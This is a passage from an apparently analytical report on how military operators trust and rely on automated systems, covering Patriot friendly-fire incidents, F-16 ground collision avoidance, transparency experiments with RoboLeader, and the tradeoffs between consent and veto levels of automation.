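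Workload and the type of task predicted aviators' use of the automation better than their reported trust did. On average, aviators rated their workload at 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. The type of task made a clear difference only when they handed over tasks on their own initiative. An aviator who reported little trust in the automation might still use it to track a target while dealing with the radio.

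Aviators also left the automation on for longer when they had switched it on without being prompted. Ranes and colleagues think this suggests that operators' control over the machine matters. That would fit the concern that people resist automation imposed on them, but timing may explain part of the difference. A prompt appeared only after performance had fallen, so aviators who responded to one may have switched the automation on later, when less of the trial remained.

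The experiment was too small to rule out a link between trust and use. With 17 participants, a study has a four in five chance of detecting a correlation between people's trust and their behaviour only if the correlation is at least about 0.63. Even if we generously count all 68 trials as independent, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.33. Patton's average correlation from earlier research was 0.15, and it would take about 350 people to have the same chance of detecting that. The aviators' results are therefore consistent with trust having either a weak effect on use or none. But they make it unlikely that trust ratings predict behaviour strongly enough for a commander to rely on the ratings.

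Trust ratings also did not match behaviour among the West Point cadets or in the drone simulation by Rebensky and colleagues. The aviators' experiment adds evidence from professionals who could choose when to use the automation, and their ratings predicted their use of it poorly. The experiment did not compare levels of automation, however, so it does not show whether full autonomy would have changed their ratings or their use.

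### From a lower rating to an abandoned machine

We can roughly estimate how much abandonment Lushenko's result would imply. The confidence intervals around his averages suggest that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the 0.09 drop in trust for full autonomy is a little over a third of a standard deviation. If trust ratings and use are correlated at 0.15, and the level of automation affects use only through trust, use would fall by about 0.05 standard deviations. That would mean that if 20 percent of operators would switch off a mixed-control machine, about 21.5 percent would switch off a fully autonomous one.

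With a stronger correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about 25 percent. That might be closer to the truth for a single operator whose trust changes over time, as in Lee's experiments. The estimate also assumes that people who only read about a machine would feel the same way when operating it. It leaves out workload and defaults, which could make operators rely more on a highly automated machine even while they trust it less.

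Officers' stated distrust is probably a better guide to decisions made in advance, such as whether to buy a weapon or send it on a mission. A commander making such a decision, like a survey respondent, has time to think and judges the machine as a whole rather than one output at a time. Officers' answers also suggest that refusals would be most common for strikes that no human has approved. But even here, the officers who supported battlefield AI more than they trusted it show that distrust need not lead to refusal.

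To measure the link between trust and behavior properly, researchers would need to ask operators how much they trust a machine at each level of automation and record what they do with it at each level. In one event in the Army project described by Mezzacappa and colleagues, 26 soldiers used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot. The researchers measured the soldiers' performance, reliance on the machines and trust, and planned to compare trust across levels of autonomy. If they compare the same soldiers' trust and reliance at each level, they could test whether those who object most to autonomy are also the ones who take back control.

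## What have operators done with highly automated weapons and aircraft in service?

In 2003, US Army crews trusted the Patriot air defence system too much, and it shot down two friendly aircraft. US forces then restricted its automatic firing. Fighter pilots, by contrast, have generally accepted a system that takes control of the aircraft without their approval. Operators have not consistently abandoned the machines with the most authority to act on their own, and some of the clearest decisions to limit automation came from commanders.

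### How the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot can shoot at aircraft and incoming missiles. In its semi-automatic mode (the consent level), an operator must authorise each engagement. In its automatic mode (the veto level), it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army's use of the automatic mode changed. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

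The engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one kind of object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to control each step of an engagement. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) mentions anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootings. The Army came home with great confidence in the automatic mode, and Hawley writes that Patriot's culture now emphasised "trusting the system without question".

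The automatic mode was at the veto level both when the Army avoided it and when the Army relied on it, so the level of automation can't explain the shift. The threat and the Army's opinion of the machine had changed.

### An aircraft mistaken for a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery queried the aircraft electronically but got no reply, because the Tornado's identification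 equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so the soldiers could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The Patriot crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

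The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, only one of which was how the Army had trained its crews and instructed them to fire. The case therefore can't show how much the level of automation mattered. It is also unclear whether the system was operating at the veto level. The Ministry of Defence says that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report puts the decision time at under ten seconds. If the crew did launch the missile, they acted on the machine's wrong classification rather than failing to veto its decision, and a rule requiring their consent would not have saved the Tornado. People in the targeting experiments accepted wrong recommendations in much the same way.

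### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shooting, Patriot units left the automatic mode on but put their launchers on standby. The system could still track and classify targets, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says this was meant to allow a "second look" before an engagement.

On 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was on a bombing run near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, according to CBS News. The Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could produce such tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft.

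The tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting the batteries only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in the automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's onboard seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead, and the pilot was killed. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

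Putting the launchers on standby partly abandoned the automatic mode, and it made the system harder to control. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator approves a particular target, but with the launchers on standby, a single order to take them off standby let the system fire at whatever target the software had already chosen. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, the kind of mode error that Ruff and Calhoun suspected in their drone simulator. Operators who distrust a machine may therefore be safer switching it to a built-in lower level of automation than improvising a way to hold it back.

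US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But in the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair because both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Such a reprimand would also give other operators a reason to dislike the veto level, where they can be blamed for a shot they did not intend.

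### What the Army researchers found

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out why the shootings had happened. He was worried about crews' lack of vigilance and their "absolute trust in automation". The researchers spent months reading the investigations, interviewing people and watching crews train. They concluded that the crews had relied on the machine without questioning it, which is misuse. They put most of the responsibility on earlier decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training did not cover this.

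Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had some reason to see the shootings as confirmation of his warning, but others reached similar conclusions. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software.

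The board also explained why this trust suited some conditions better than others. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. US Patriot units also engaged two friendly aircraft. Because real missiles were so rare, those two made up 18 percent of the 11 targets the units engaged. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the error rate was about one in 20,000 sorties, which might look excellent in a test. In a heavy missile attack, the same error rate would produce a much smaller share of wrong targets, and a crew that stopped to check each target might be too slow.

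### Did crews use the automatic mode less afterwards?

US forces cut back on automatic firing, although it is unclear by how much. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrives. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction did no visible harm. It was still in place in 2017.

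Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that some units also made it standard practice to keep their launchers on standby. The Army later replaced this workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley describes it as a step back from fully automated engagements. This is the best evidence that people who used the automatic mode came to want less of it.

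Hawley's accounts differ on who wanted a second look. In 2011 he wrote that crews apparently did, and in 2017 that commanders apparently did. If it was the crews, this is a case of operators partly abandoning a machine at the veto level, but if it was the commanders, the crews may have just followed orders. Either way, a log of the mode switch would not have shown the change, because launchers on standby could belong to a battery that was still in automatic mode.

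Crews continued to make similar mistakes after the war. In 2006 Hawley helped to evaluate a major software upgrade, when the Army was also testing a larger command team to replace the two people in a van who had made the firing decisions. Friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. In 2017 he reported that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for. Although the Army had restricted the machine, operators had not necessarily become better at spotting its mistakes.

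Whether the restrictions were disuse depends on the threat. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, it made sense to give up some speed for more checking. But Hawley also warns that operators could keep such tight control that they can't cope with a mass missile attack.

### A system that takes the controls from pilots

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has even more authority when it acts, because it steers the aircraft away from the ground without first getting the pilot's approval. The US Air Force introduced it for routine F-16 operations in 2014.

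For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Pilots generally received Auto-GCAS well and, in the researchers' judgement, trusted it appropriately. Its performance, including the lives it had saved, informed their trust, but they kept a healthy scepticism. When something went wrong, they tended to blame the hardware. That could protect the software's reputation, just as an explanation for an aid's mistakes kept people relying on it in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues.

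Pilots reported that activations did not harm the system's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. During an activation the machine overrules the pilot, so a general dislike of machine authority should have shown up there. The researchers were also surprised to find that a cockpit cue that an activation is approaching could change how pilots fly. Treating the cue as a guide to how low they could safely go would be a form of misuse.

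Pilots soon had evidence that the system worked. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the system was first credited with saving an F-16 in Syria. By September 2016 it had been credited with saving four lives, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. Popular Science describes two later cases over Nevada, about six months apart, in which pilots lost consciousness under high acceleration and the system recovered the aircraft.

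An unconscious pilot can't take advice, give consent or use a veto, so a lower level of automation would have been useless in those cases. The system is an unusual test of whether people resist automation, because in such an emergency the pilot has no control left to lose and the pilot's own life is at stake.

A needless activation also usually costs little compared with a crash. Suppose, as an illustration, that it does a thousandth as much harm. If $p$ is the share of activations that prevent a crash, the system is worth leaving on when

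$$1000\,p > 1-p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{1001} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Pilots could therefore put up with many needless activations and still be right to keep the system on. That tradeoff would change in combat if a sudden climb exposed the aircraft to enemy fire. It also differs for Patriot, where a single wrong engagement can kill a friendly crew.

Even so, the developers did not rely on pilots tolerating nuisance activations. The test pilots' trust depended on the software producing almost none, an escape manoeuvre like the one they would have flown themselves, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the system from its engineers' point of view, credit its success partly to a close fit between the cultures of the engineers and the test pilots.

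The F-16's earlier system only warned pilots to pull up. A former F-16 pilot recalls in Fighter Sweep that it usually warned late and gave nuisance alarms and false commands. This is one pilot's recollection, but it suggests that the less automated system was the more annoying one, contrary to the idea that giving a system more authority leads operators to abandon it. However, the newer system probably also activated falsely less often, so pilots may have received it better because it was more reliable rather than because it was more automated.

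The evidence on whether pilots left the system on is indirect. In a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, their use of the system was strongly related to how useful they found it. Good reviews and documented rescues also suggest that many pilots kept it on. But surveys and interviews can't establish how often pilots switched it off. That would require flight records showing who disabled the system, when and why.

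### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

Air forces now plan to have fighter pilots command uncrewed aircraft that carry out complex orders by themselves. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) used an F-16 simulator to test how people might work with these aircraft. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each directed four uncrewed aircraft on missions to destroy enemy air defences. The aircraft combined their sensor readings into a score showing how likely each object was to be a real target rather than a decoy.

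Participants had orders to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack, but the scores were wrong on some missions. Participants could check a score before acting by opening the readings from each aircraft. Scielzo and Lin also used the running trust score from the experiment by Hartzler and colleagues, and again found it informative about how people responded to recommendations.

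This experiment studied the accuracy of recommendations, not whether pilots reject aircraft with more authority, but it points to the kind of abandonment that may matter most in service. Scielzo and Lin warn that pilots whose expectations are disappointed may start to micromanage the uncrewed aircraft, which adds to their workload. The aircraft would still count as in use, but the pilots would be doing much of the work the aircraft were supposed to take over.

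### Operators, commanders and buyers

When a force stops using a machine, the operators may have had little part in the decision. In these cases, very different people made it.

| What happened | Who decided | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot launchers kept on standby | Crews or their commanders | A friendly aircraft shot down |
| Patriot units lost authority to fire | Air Force command | Two friendly aircraft shot down |
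| Aegis ships set to require permission to fire | Naval command | Risk that an accidental launch starts a conflict |
| An officer on the USS *Vincennes* covered a screen with notes | One operator | Discomfort with computers |
| A new US air traffic control system was dropped | The aviation authority | Controllers' reluctance and doubts about reliability |
| Collision avoidance reached fighters decades late | The Pentagon | Technical limits and cost |

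Aegis is a naval air defence system that can fire automatically. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, opens with a fictional attack on an Aegis destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set the system to require an operator's permission to fire, and the ship is hit before the crew can respond. Montgomery describes requiring permission as standard practice for a peacetime navy. Commanders do so because a mistaken launch could be taken for an attack, so an operator who never uses automatic firing on such a ship may still trust it completely.

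The *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, provides a rare example of an individual operator's disuse. *Machine Failing* cites a *Newsweek* investigation that found that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and, according to a colleague, used his screen to hold sticky notes. The Aegis data correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. They may have misread the data rather than distrusted it, because the display didn't show how fast altitude was changing and operators had to work it out by comparing readings.

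Operators can also influence other people's decisions to abandon a system. Hawley (2007) reports that the US aviation authority had spent more than $3.5 billion on a new air traffic control system when the system failed in the 1990s. He attributes the failure partly to controllers' reluctance to accept the system and partly to tests suggesting that it might not be reliable enough. Although this is a civilian case, it shows how operators' distrust can help stop a system before it enters service. The two reasons are hard to separate because the controllers may have been responding to the same faults as the testers.

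A delay in adopting automation does not necessarily mean that pilots distrust it. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the US Air Force adopted automatic ground collision avoidance nearly 30 years after engineers developed it. The early version worked, but data storage was not yet good enough for operational aircraft. The prospect of saving money by losing fewer aircraft finally persuaded the Pentagon.

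The people who restrict a machine may also face different risks from those who operate it. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries even before the 2003 shootings, because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. The Defense Science Board says that the pilot believed it was an enemy system. When the Air Force later withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, it was protecting its own pilots from mistakes by Army units, but the troops that Patriot defended would have faced much of the danger if more enemy missiles had come.

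A greater threat can instead lead militaries to accept automation they consider risky. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that countries are more likely to accept risky automation in their nuclear forces if they fear losing the ability to retaliate after an attack. Their argument is about governments, not operators, but Patriot's history is similar. The Army had judged the automatic mode unsuitable, but turned to it when crews could not respond quickly enough to Scuds.

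These cases show that each pattern occurs, but not how common it is. Shootings lead to inquiries and rescues make the news, but there may be no public record when a crew ignores a correct warning without consequences or a pilot switches a system off and lands safely. The cases also don't isolate the effect of the level of automation. The introduction of Weapon Safe might have allowed a comparison of veto and consent within Patriot units, but new training and command arrangements came in over the same period, so a simple before-and-after count would have mixed their effects with that of Weapon Safe.

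## Which designs and training keep reliance in line with what the machine can do?

Operators can rely on a machine too much, as Patriot crews did, or too little, as when they switch off a working drone. Simply raising or lowering their trust would ease one problem and worsen the other. The best-tested alternative is to show operators why a machine recommends something. This reduced overreliance in some experiments and both overreliance and underreliance in others. It seems to help most when operators can check the reason against something they know. Nearly all the tests used machines that gave advice or waited for consent, so there is much less evidence about machines that act unless an operator vetoes them.

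### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

Many military experiments on transparency use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model's three levels of information. The first covers the machine's current state, goals and plans. The second covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. The third covers its predictions, its likelihood of success and its uncertainty.

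At the first level, the drone on the desert road might report that it is labelling a vehicle hostile. The second level would add that the vehicle carries a gun mount, and the third that the drone is 80 percent sure and expects the vehicle to reach the convoy's route in ten minutes. An operator who knows that a friendly unit has similar gun mounts can use the second level to spot a mistaken label, which the first level alone would not reveal.

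A designer could show predictions without reasons, but most experiments add each level on top of the previous one, so they don't test whether predictions (the third level) would help without reasons (the second).

The 2018 paper also proposes letting information flow both ways between the operator and the machine. If a machine plans a detour because of fog, an operator who knows the fog has cleared could tell it to ignore the fog and plan again. Operators could then correct a bad plan instead of having to accept it or take over the whole job.

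### Watching a robot squad member

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early test of the model in which 45 students watched a simulated robot travel with a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current condition, such as its battery level. A second also saw areas that helped or endangered the robot, which explained changes in its condition. A third saw predictions and uncertainty as well.

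Trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the second group, on a scale from 11 to 77, and fell slightly in the other two. The overall pattern was barely significant (p = 0.045), but the differences between pairs of groups were not, and a second trust questionnaire showed no effect. Boyce and colleagues say the study is better seen as a pilot because it had only 15 people per group.

The students could not accept, reject or switch off anything, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about reliance. But it shows that people may ignore information a designer adds. When asked what they found useful, 12 of the 15 people in the third group named the display of the robot's current condition, and nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty markings.

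### A reason that operators can check

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments whose main measure was reliance. In each, 60 people, mostly students, supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles while watching video for threats. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours over three missions, and 12 of the suggestions were right. It changed the route only if the operator agreed, which is the consent level. Messages from a commander gave operators the information they needed to spot the wrong suggestions, such as news that a hazard had cleared.

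One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. The second group also saw a reason for it, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third group saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report behind it. In the first experiment, people had information about hazards only on their current route. In the second experiment, they had it for both routes, and RoboLeader gave longer reasons that included the weight it gave each hazard. The percentages below come from dividing the average number of mistakes by the number of wrong or right suggestions.

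| | Wrong suggestions accepted (misuse) | Right suggestions rejected (disuse) | Correct decisions, out of 18 | Trust, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| No reason | 54% | 7% | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 19% | 9% | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| Reason and age of report | 44% | 6% | 14.7 | 61.6 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| No reason | 17% | 31% | 13.2 | 51.0 |
| Reason | 15% | 32% | 13.3 | 51.8 |
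| Reason and age of report | 25% | 26% | 13.4 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, misuse fell by about two thirds when the agent gave a reason for its suggestion (p = 0.001), while disuse stayed almost unchanged. People could probably tell from "possible roadside bomb" which of the commander's messages to compare with the suggestion. Much of the misuse returned when the agent also gave the age of the report (p = 0.016). Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous and led people to defer to the agent. A four-hour-old report, for example, may be out of date or still the latest news.

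People trusted the agent least with the display that helped them supervise it best. A force that chose among these displays by trust ratings would have picked the one that included the age of the report, even though people accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions with it as with the display that gave only the reason.

Some of what Wright and colleagues count as complacency may have been sensible. The instructions in the first experiment said that the proposed detour was at least as safe as the original route. A busy operator who believed this could accept every suggestion without putting the convoy in more danger, though some detours would be needless. In the second experiment, people could also see hazards on the detour, so accepting every suggestion no longer made sense. This may be why they accepted few wrong suggestions, even when the agent gave no reason for them.

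The second experiment found no significant effect of reasons on either kind of mistake. Results differed more between the two experiments. Among people who got no reasons, those in the second experiment, who had information about both routes, had far less misuse but over four times as much disuse as those in the first. They overrode RoboLeader 49 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the first experiment, when the right figure was 33 percent. They also made slightly fewer correct decisions. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different people and the second task was more complicated, but it suggests that more information can make operators more willing to overrule a machine without making them better at judging when to do so.

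Reasons may also affect people differently. According to the 2018 paper, when people saw reasons in the second experiment, those who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency did better than those who scored high. But the questionnaire may not have measured complacency. High scorers trusted RoboLeader less and rejected more of its good suggestions, the opposite of what one would expect from complacent people. Wright and colleagues describe scoring answers from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement, so a high score may have indicated doubt about machines.

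### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest evidence that transparency can reduce both kinds of mistake. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with an agent that offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions with a basic display of the plans, eight with reasons added, and eight with reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

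Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reports that misuse and disuse fell with the two more transparent displays. The design may have helped, because an operator who doubted the preferred plan had another one ready. By contrast, rejecting a drone's label or taking over its route usually means more work for the operator.

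In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other predictions. People again performed best with the fullest display and improved most clearly at rejecting wrong recommendations, but this time they took longer to decide.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed these and similar experiments for Australia's defence research organisation. She found that showing operators the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes reduced it. The effects on trust were inconsistent. Most of the experiments came from the same US Army research group, so tests by other groups would be especially useful.

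At the veto level, the machine's reasons can help only with the outputs an operator examines. Suppose reasons reduce misuse of those outputs from 54 to 19 percent, as in the first RoboLeader experiment, but the operator examines only 60 percent of all outputs. Every mistake in the other 40 percent gets through, so misuse across all outputs falls from about 72 to 51 percent.

### Showing how sure the machine is

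A display of the machine's confidence could help operators decide what to check. Suppose a drone working at the veto level labels 100 vehicles, 8 of them wrongly. The operator has time to check 40 labels and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones they check. If they pick labels at random, about 5.4 wrong ones will remain on average. If the drone shows its confidence and 6 of the 8 wrong labels are among the 40 it is least certain about, checking those 40 will leave an average of 3.2.

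This works only if the drone tends to report low confidence when it is wrong. RoboLeader and Mercado's planning agent made mistakes because they lacked information that the operator had, and a machine can assign high confidence to a conclusion that depends on information it lacks. If only one of the drone's 8 mistakes were among its 40 least certain labels, an operator who used its confidence to choose which labels to check would leave 7.2 wrong labels on the map, more than an operator who checked at random.

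Displays of uncertainty have had mixed results in experiments. The 2018 paper describes work by Helldin and colleagues, in which people classified targets more accurately and trusted an automated classifier more when they could see its uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors. They also took longer and found the work harder. In a later study of the robot squad member, trust was highest when the display included predictions, and adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. One difference is that the people classifying targets had to decide what to do with each output, while those watching the robot mostly had to follow what it was doing.

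### Do explanations work for learning systems?

A machine that has learned its behaviour from data is harder to explain, because there may be no simple rule to display. Barnes and colleagues describe one way around this. The planning software that inspired Mercado's experiment lets the operator compare plans by fuel use, time to target and other outcomes, without showing how it computes them. The operator can then reject a plan that would reach the target too late without understanding the algorithm, but the comparison won't reveal that the software has misidentified the target.

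Some direct evidence also supports explaining the algorithm. In a 2015 study by Zhou and Chen, summarised in the 2018 paper, displays of how a machine-learning system worked made people better at monitoring it and more willing to accept its results. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the results people accept are mostly right. Barnes and colleagues report more useful measures from work by Wang and colleagues on a simulated robot that explained its decisions in text. Preliminary results suggested that people who understood the basis of the robot's decisions were less prone to both misuse and disuse, even when it was not very capable.

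*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, concludes that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust, and that transparency does not always make trust better calibrated. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) found that the best-performing team did not have the most trust, and that good communication could not make up for a robot that was too unreliable. The people in that study were simulated, so its results depend on how well the model represents real operators.

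### Training people to expect failures

Training could begin before the machine makes its first mistake in service. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes asking team members before a mission how much they trust a robot, then teaching them what it can do and where it may fail. The survey may be less useful than the teaching, because trust ratings have been poor predictors of what operators do.

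One reason to teach operators how a machine fails is that they may not find out otherwise. Patriot crews' training did not cover the misclassifications that testers had already found. Ordinary practice may not reveal failures either, because a good machine seldom fails. If a drone labels vehicles correctly 92 percent of the time, a trainee who watches it label 20 has about a one in five chance of seeing no mistakes. The trainee would have to watch 36 labels to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake.

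An instructor can add more failures to training, but a trainee who sees the drone get half its labels wrong may conclude that it is useless and switch it off. It would be safer to use the extra failures to teach what mistakes look like, and to tell trainees separately how often they occur in service. Explanations alone can lead people to trust a machine even when they shouldn't, as happened when Dzindolet and colleagues explained an aid's mistakes.

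Training and feedback have had modest measured effects so far. Accuracy figures and feedback helped the students in Shaw's study judge which drones to trust, but barely improved their performance. Manual practice has done more to reduce misuse. In the flight simulation, ten minutes of it helped people catch later failures. Manual practice suits the veto level, where operators otherwise get little of it, but the force must occasionally give up some of the automation's benefit to provide it.

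### Setting the level for each stage

Designers can also limit misuse by choosing what to automate. Barnes and colleagues, drawing on the four-stage model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, consider filtering information a good candidate for automation, but say that choosing an action with important consequences usually requires human oversight. They would let machines handle routine jobs, such as keeping convoy vehicles apart, and emergencies that leave no time to ask, such as an imminent collision. Under this approach, the drone might find and photograph vehicles without asking, label them unless the operator vetoes it, and wait for consent before rerouting the convoy.

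The experiments on command aids support this rule, since wrong recommendations generally did more harm than wrong information. Following the rule may also reduce refusals, because the officers in Lushenko's survey objected most to machines that decide alone whether to kill.

But human control of the last stage offers little protection from mistakes in the earlier ones. If the drone has labelled a friendly vehicle hostile and nobody has checked, an operator who carefully considers the new route is still using a wrong map. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the same problem. A request for consent therefore needs to include the evidence behind it, such as the drone's photographs.

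Using a different level of automation at every stage could also leave a drone's operator unsure what the drone was set to do. Ruff and Calhoun suspected this kind of mode error when two related tasks had different levels.

### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection to requiring consent is that operators may not have time to give it properly. Barnes and colleagues accept that human agreement to each decision may be impractical when conditions change quickly. The RoboLeader experiments avoided this problem by pausing the simulation while people decided. In the second experiment, people who were shown reasons took an average of 12.5 seconds per suggestion. A Patriot operator has about 15 seconds to veto an engagement while the battle continues.

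Suppose the drone produces a label every 5 seconds and each check takes 12.5 seconds. As before, the operator can check 40 of every 100 labels and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones among those 40. The level of automation and the operator's habits determine what happens to the other 60.

| | Wrong labels on the map | Vehicles with no label |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, and the operator approves the rest unread | 5.4 | 0 |
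| Consent, and the operator leaves the rest waiting | 0.6 | 60 |
| Veto | 5.4 | 0 |

An operator who approves labels without reading them gets the same map as under veto, but with 60 more clicks. The log will also record that a person approved every label, which could leave the operator responsible for mistakes they had no time to find. Transparency can worsen the time shortage. In the second RoboLeader experiment, people who saw the agent's reasons took about 15 percent longer to decide than those who didn't (a borderline result) and were no more accurate. At that pace, an operator already falling behind would check about 13 percent fewer suggestions.

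One answer is to have operators supervise fewer machines, or to ask for their consent only on the few decisions that matter most. Another is to make more decisions before the mission. Barnes and colleagues describe systems in which the operator agrees in advance when the machine may take control, and missile defences that operators can override until a critical moment, after which they fire automatically. People give more thought to rules made in advance than to a hurried approval, but those rules have to cover the situations the machine will meet. Patriot's criteria for enemy missiles did not allow for a Tornado descending towards its base.
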